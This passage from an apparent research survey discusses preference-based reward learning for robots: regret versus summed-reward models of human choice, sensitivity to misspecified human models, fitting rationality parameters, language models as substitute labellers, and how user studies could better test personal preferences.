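Some of the disagreement may come from the formula rather than the people. In the usual model, people add up the reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge how good the decisions were. This idea was later used in contrastive preference learning.

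Suppose every step costs a robot one point until it reaches its goal, which is five steps away. In one clip the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips collect −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose between them at random. Knox and colleagues instead calculate the regret of each clip, meaning how much worse off its decisions left the robot:

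regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

The clip that approaches the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the other has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With this difference in regret, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the clip that approaches the goal a 98% chance of being picked.

The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within a clip, so the usual formula ranks the clip of the car about to crash higher.

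To test which model fits people better, the researchers taught online workers to steer a delivery van around a grid. Workers gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and usually lost one or two for each step. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. On judgements held back from fitting, the cross-entropy was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the usual model, which adds up rewards, and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model therefore gave people's answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the usual model. It describes people's answers better but leaves most of the variation in them unexplained.

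The regret model's advantage for the final policy was clearest when labels were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 judgements, rewards learned under it led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the usual model, and with 180 or more, both always did. The usual model needed a second batch of comparisons to match that result, which Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to improve it. Without that batch, it produced driving worse than random.

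The usual formula also cannot distinguish between some rewards that call for different behaviour. If a robot loses a point per step, adding 2 to the reward for every step turns the loss into a gain, and the robot should now avoid the goal for ever. But two clips of the same length gain the same amount, so the formula predicts the same answers as before. A model based on regret can distinguish between the two rewards, because the change alters which decisions are best. However, it assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they do not know the task well. It also requires the program to work out the best possible behaviour for every reward it considers.

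Most programs still model people's preferences by adding up rewards. If people are judging decisions instead, the network learns how far each action falls short of the best one, and the program then uses this shortfall as if it were a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error.

It may be possible to change how people answer instead. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried displaying each clip's regret or total reward, training people to calculate one or the other, and rewording the question. Each approach brought answers significantly closer to at least one of these two models of preference. People trained to add up rewards did so more consistently, but the rewards learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. People trained to judge by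 regret in one game no longer did so when they moved to another, perhaps because they were tired. A human label therefore depends partly on the question and the training, so papers should report both along with the number of labels.

### How much a wrong model matters

No formula will describe people exactly, so reward learning needs to tolerate small errors in its model of human behaviour. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that a small, carefully constructed bias in someone's behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error in the learned reward. But they also identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so that better models of people reliably lead to better rewards.

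In the noisily rational model with β = 1, the same small change in behaviour can shift the inferred rewards by very different amounts. If a person picks the better of two paths 99.9% of the time, the inferred difference in reward is 6.9. At 99.99%, it is 9.2. The same increase of 0.09 percentage points near 50% would move the estimate by only 0.004. Small errors therefore distort the estimate most where the model treats some choices as almost impossible.

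Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) report in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* that irrational behaviour can even help a robot infer a person's reward. A perfectly rational person always picks the low cup path, whether it is slightly better or much better. Someone who follows the noisily rational model with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if the difference in reward is 1 and 88% if it is 2, so repeated choices reveal how strongly they prefer it. The robot gains this information only if it has the right model of the person's errors. If it mistakes a systematic bias for random error, it may learn the wrong reward.

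One practical remedy is to measure β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) found that fitting β to people's behaviour improves the learned reward. For example, if a person picks the better option 62% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, β is about 0.5. Measuring β this way requires some choices for which researchers already know the reward, such as those in a practice task with an assigned goal, but the person may be more or less careful when pursuing their own goal.

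Fitting β does not correct errors in the robot's list of options. Suppose the low cup path is worth 3 and the high one 2, but the list contains ten almost identical versions of the high path. At β = 1, the model gives the low path a probability of only 21%, although nobody would think of the ten versions as separate choices. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by reducing the influence of options that resemble many others. The problem matters most for pushes and demonstrations, where the robot generates the list of alternatives itself, and less for comparisons of two clips, where the person sees both options.

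### Language models as stand-in teachers

A language or vision-language model can also serve as the teacher. It can judge clips without a hand-written reward function, and it may detect that a robot has fallen over even if the prompt doesn't mention falls. But it lacks both the main scientific advantage of a script, which is a known right answer, and the main advantage of a person, whose answers are what the robot is supposed to learn.

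The evidence from 2025 supports using such models only with human checks, like those used for the StyleDrive dataset. On Munje and colleagues' questions about crowded scenes, that year's models matched people's answers less well than a simple rule-based program did, though newer models would probably do better. Even a simulated teacher that always gave the majority's answer would be a poor substitute for a group of people who disagree.

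Even a more capable model cannot infer from common sense where a particular person keeps their coffee, a limit that FLEX acknowledged in 2026. Someone could describe an imaginary user to the model and ask it to answer as that user, but the test would then measure how well the robot recovers the description. The results can also be circular if the same model labels the training clips and judges the finished robot, because a mistake that it makes consistently will count as success.

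### What a better test would involve

Recent papers do include people, usually in small numbers and with assigned goals. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people who were not among its authors each compared 50 pairs of clips for two robot-arm tasks, after reading a description of what the robot should do. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of simulated robots. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards, yet policies trained on their ratings did almost as well as those trained on simulated ones. The difference between people and simulated teachers may therefore sometimes matter little on the benchmark's measure, though that measure doesn't test whether the eight people got what they wanted.

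The user study for *CRED* (2026) came closer to real use because the researchers ran the learned rewards on physical robots. Each participant answered six questions per task. The researchers then scored each learned reward by its correlation with a reward they had defined, rather than by asking participants whether the robot now behaved as they wished.

A sounder test would let people teach the robot their own objectives. Because there would be no known right answer, the person who taught the robot would have to judge the result, preferably without knowing which robot is theirs. Tucker and colleagues did something similar in a blind test of exoskeleton gaits, but only against random alternatives. Better comparisons would be a sensible default and a robot taught by somebody else, since a method that has captured personal preferences should beat both.

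The test also needs people who played no part in developing the method. If researchers adjust β, the features or the wording of the questions until the method works for one group, they need a new group to find out whether it works in general. Before that stage, scripts are still useful for finding programming errors and ruling out algorithms that fail even with a perfect teacher.
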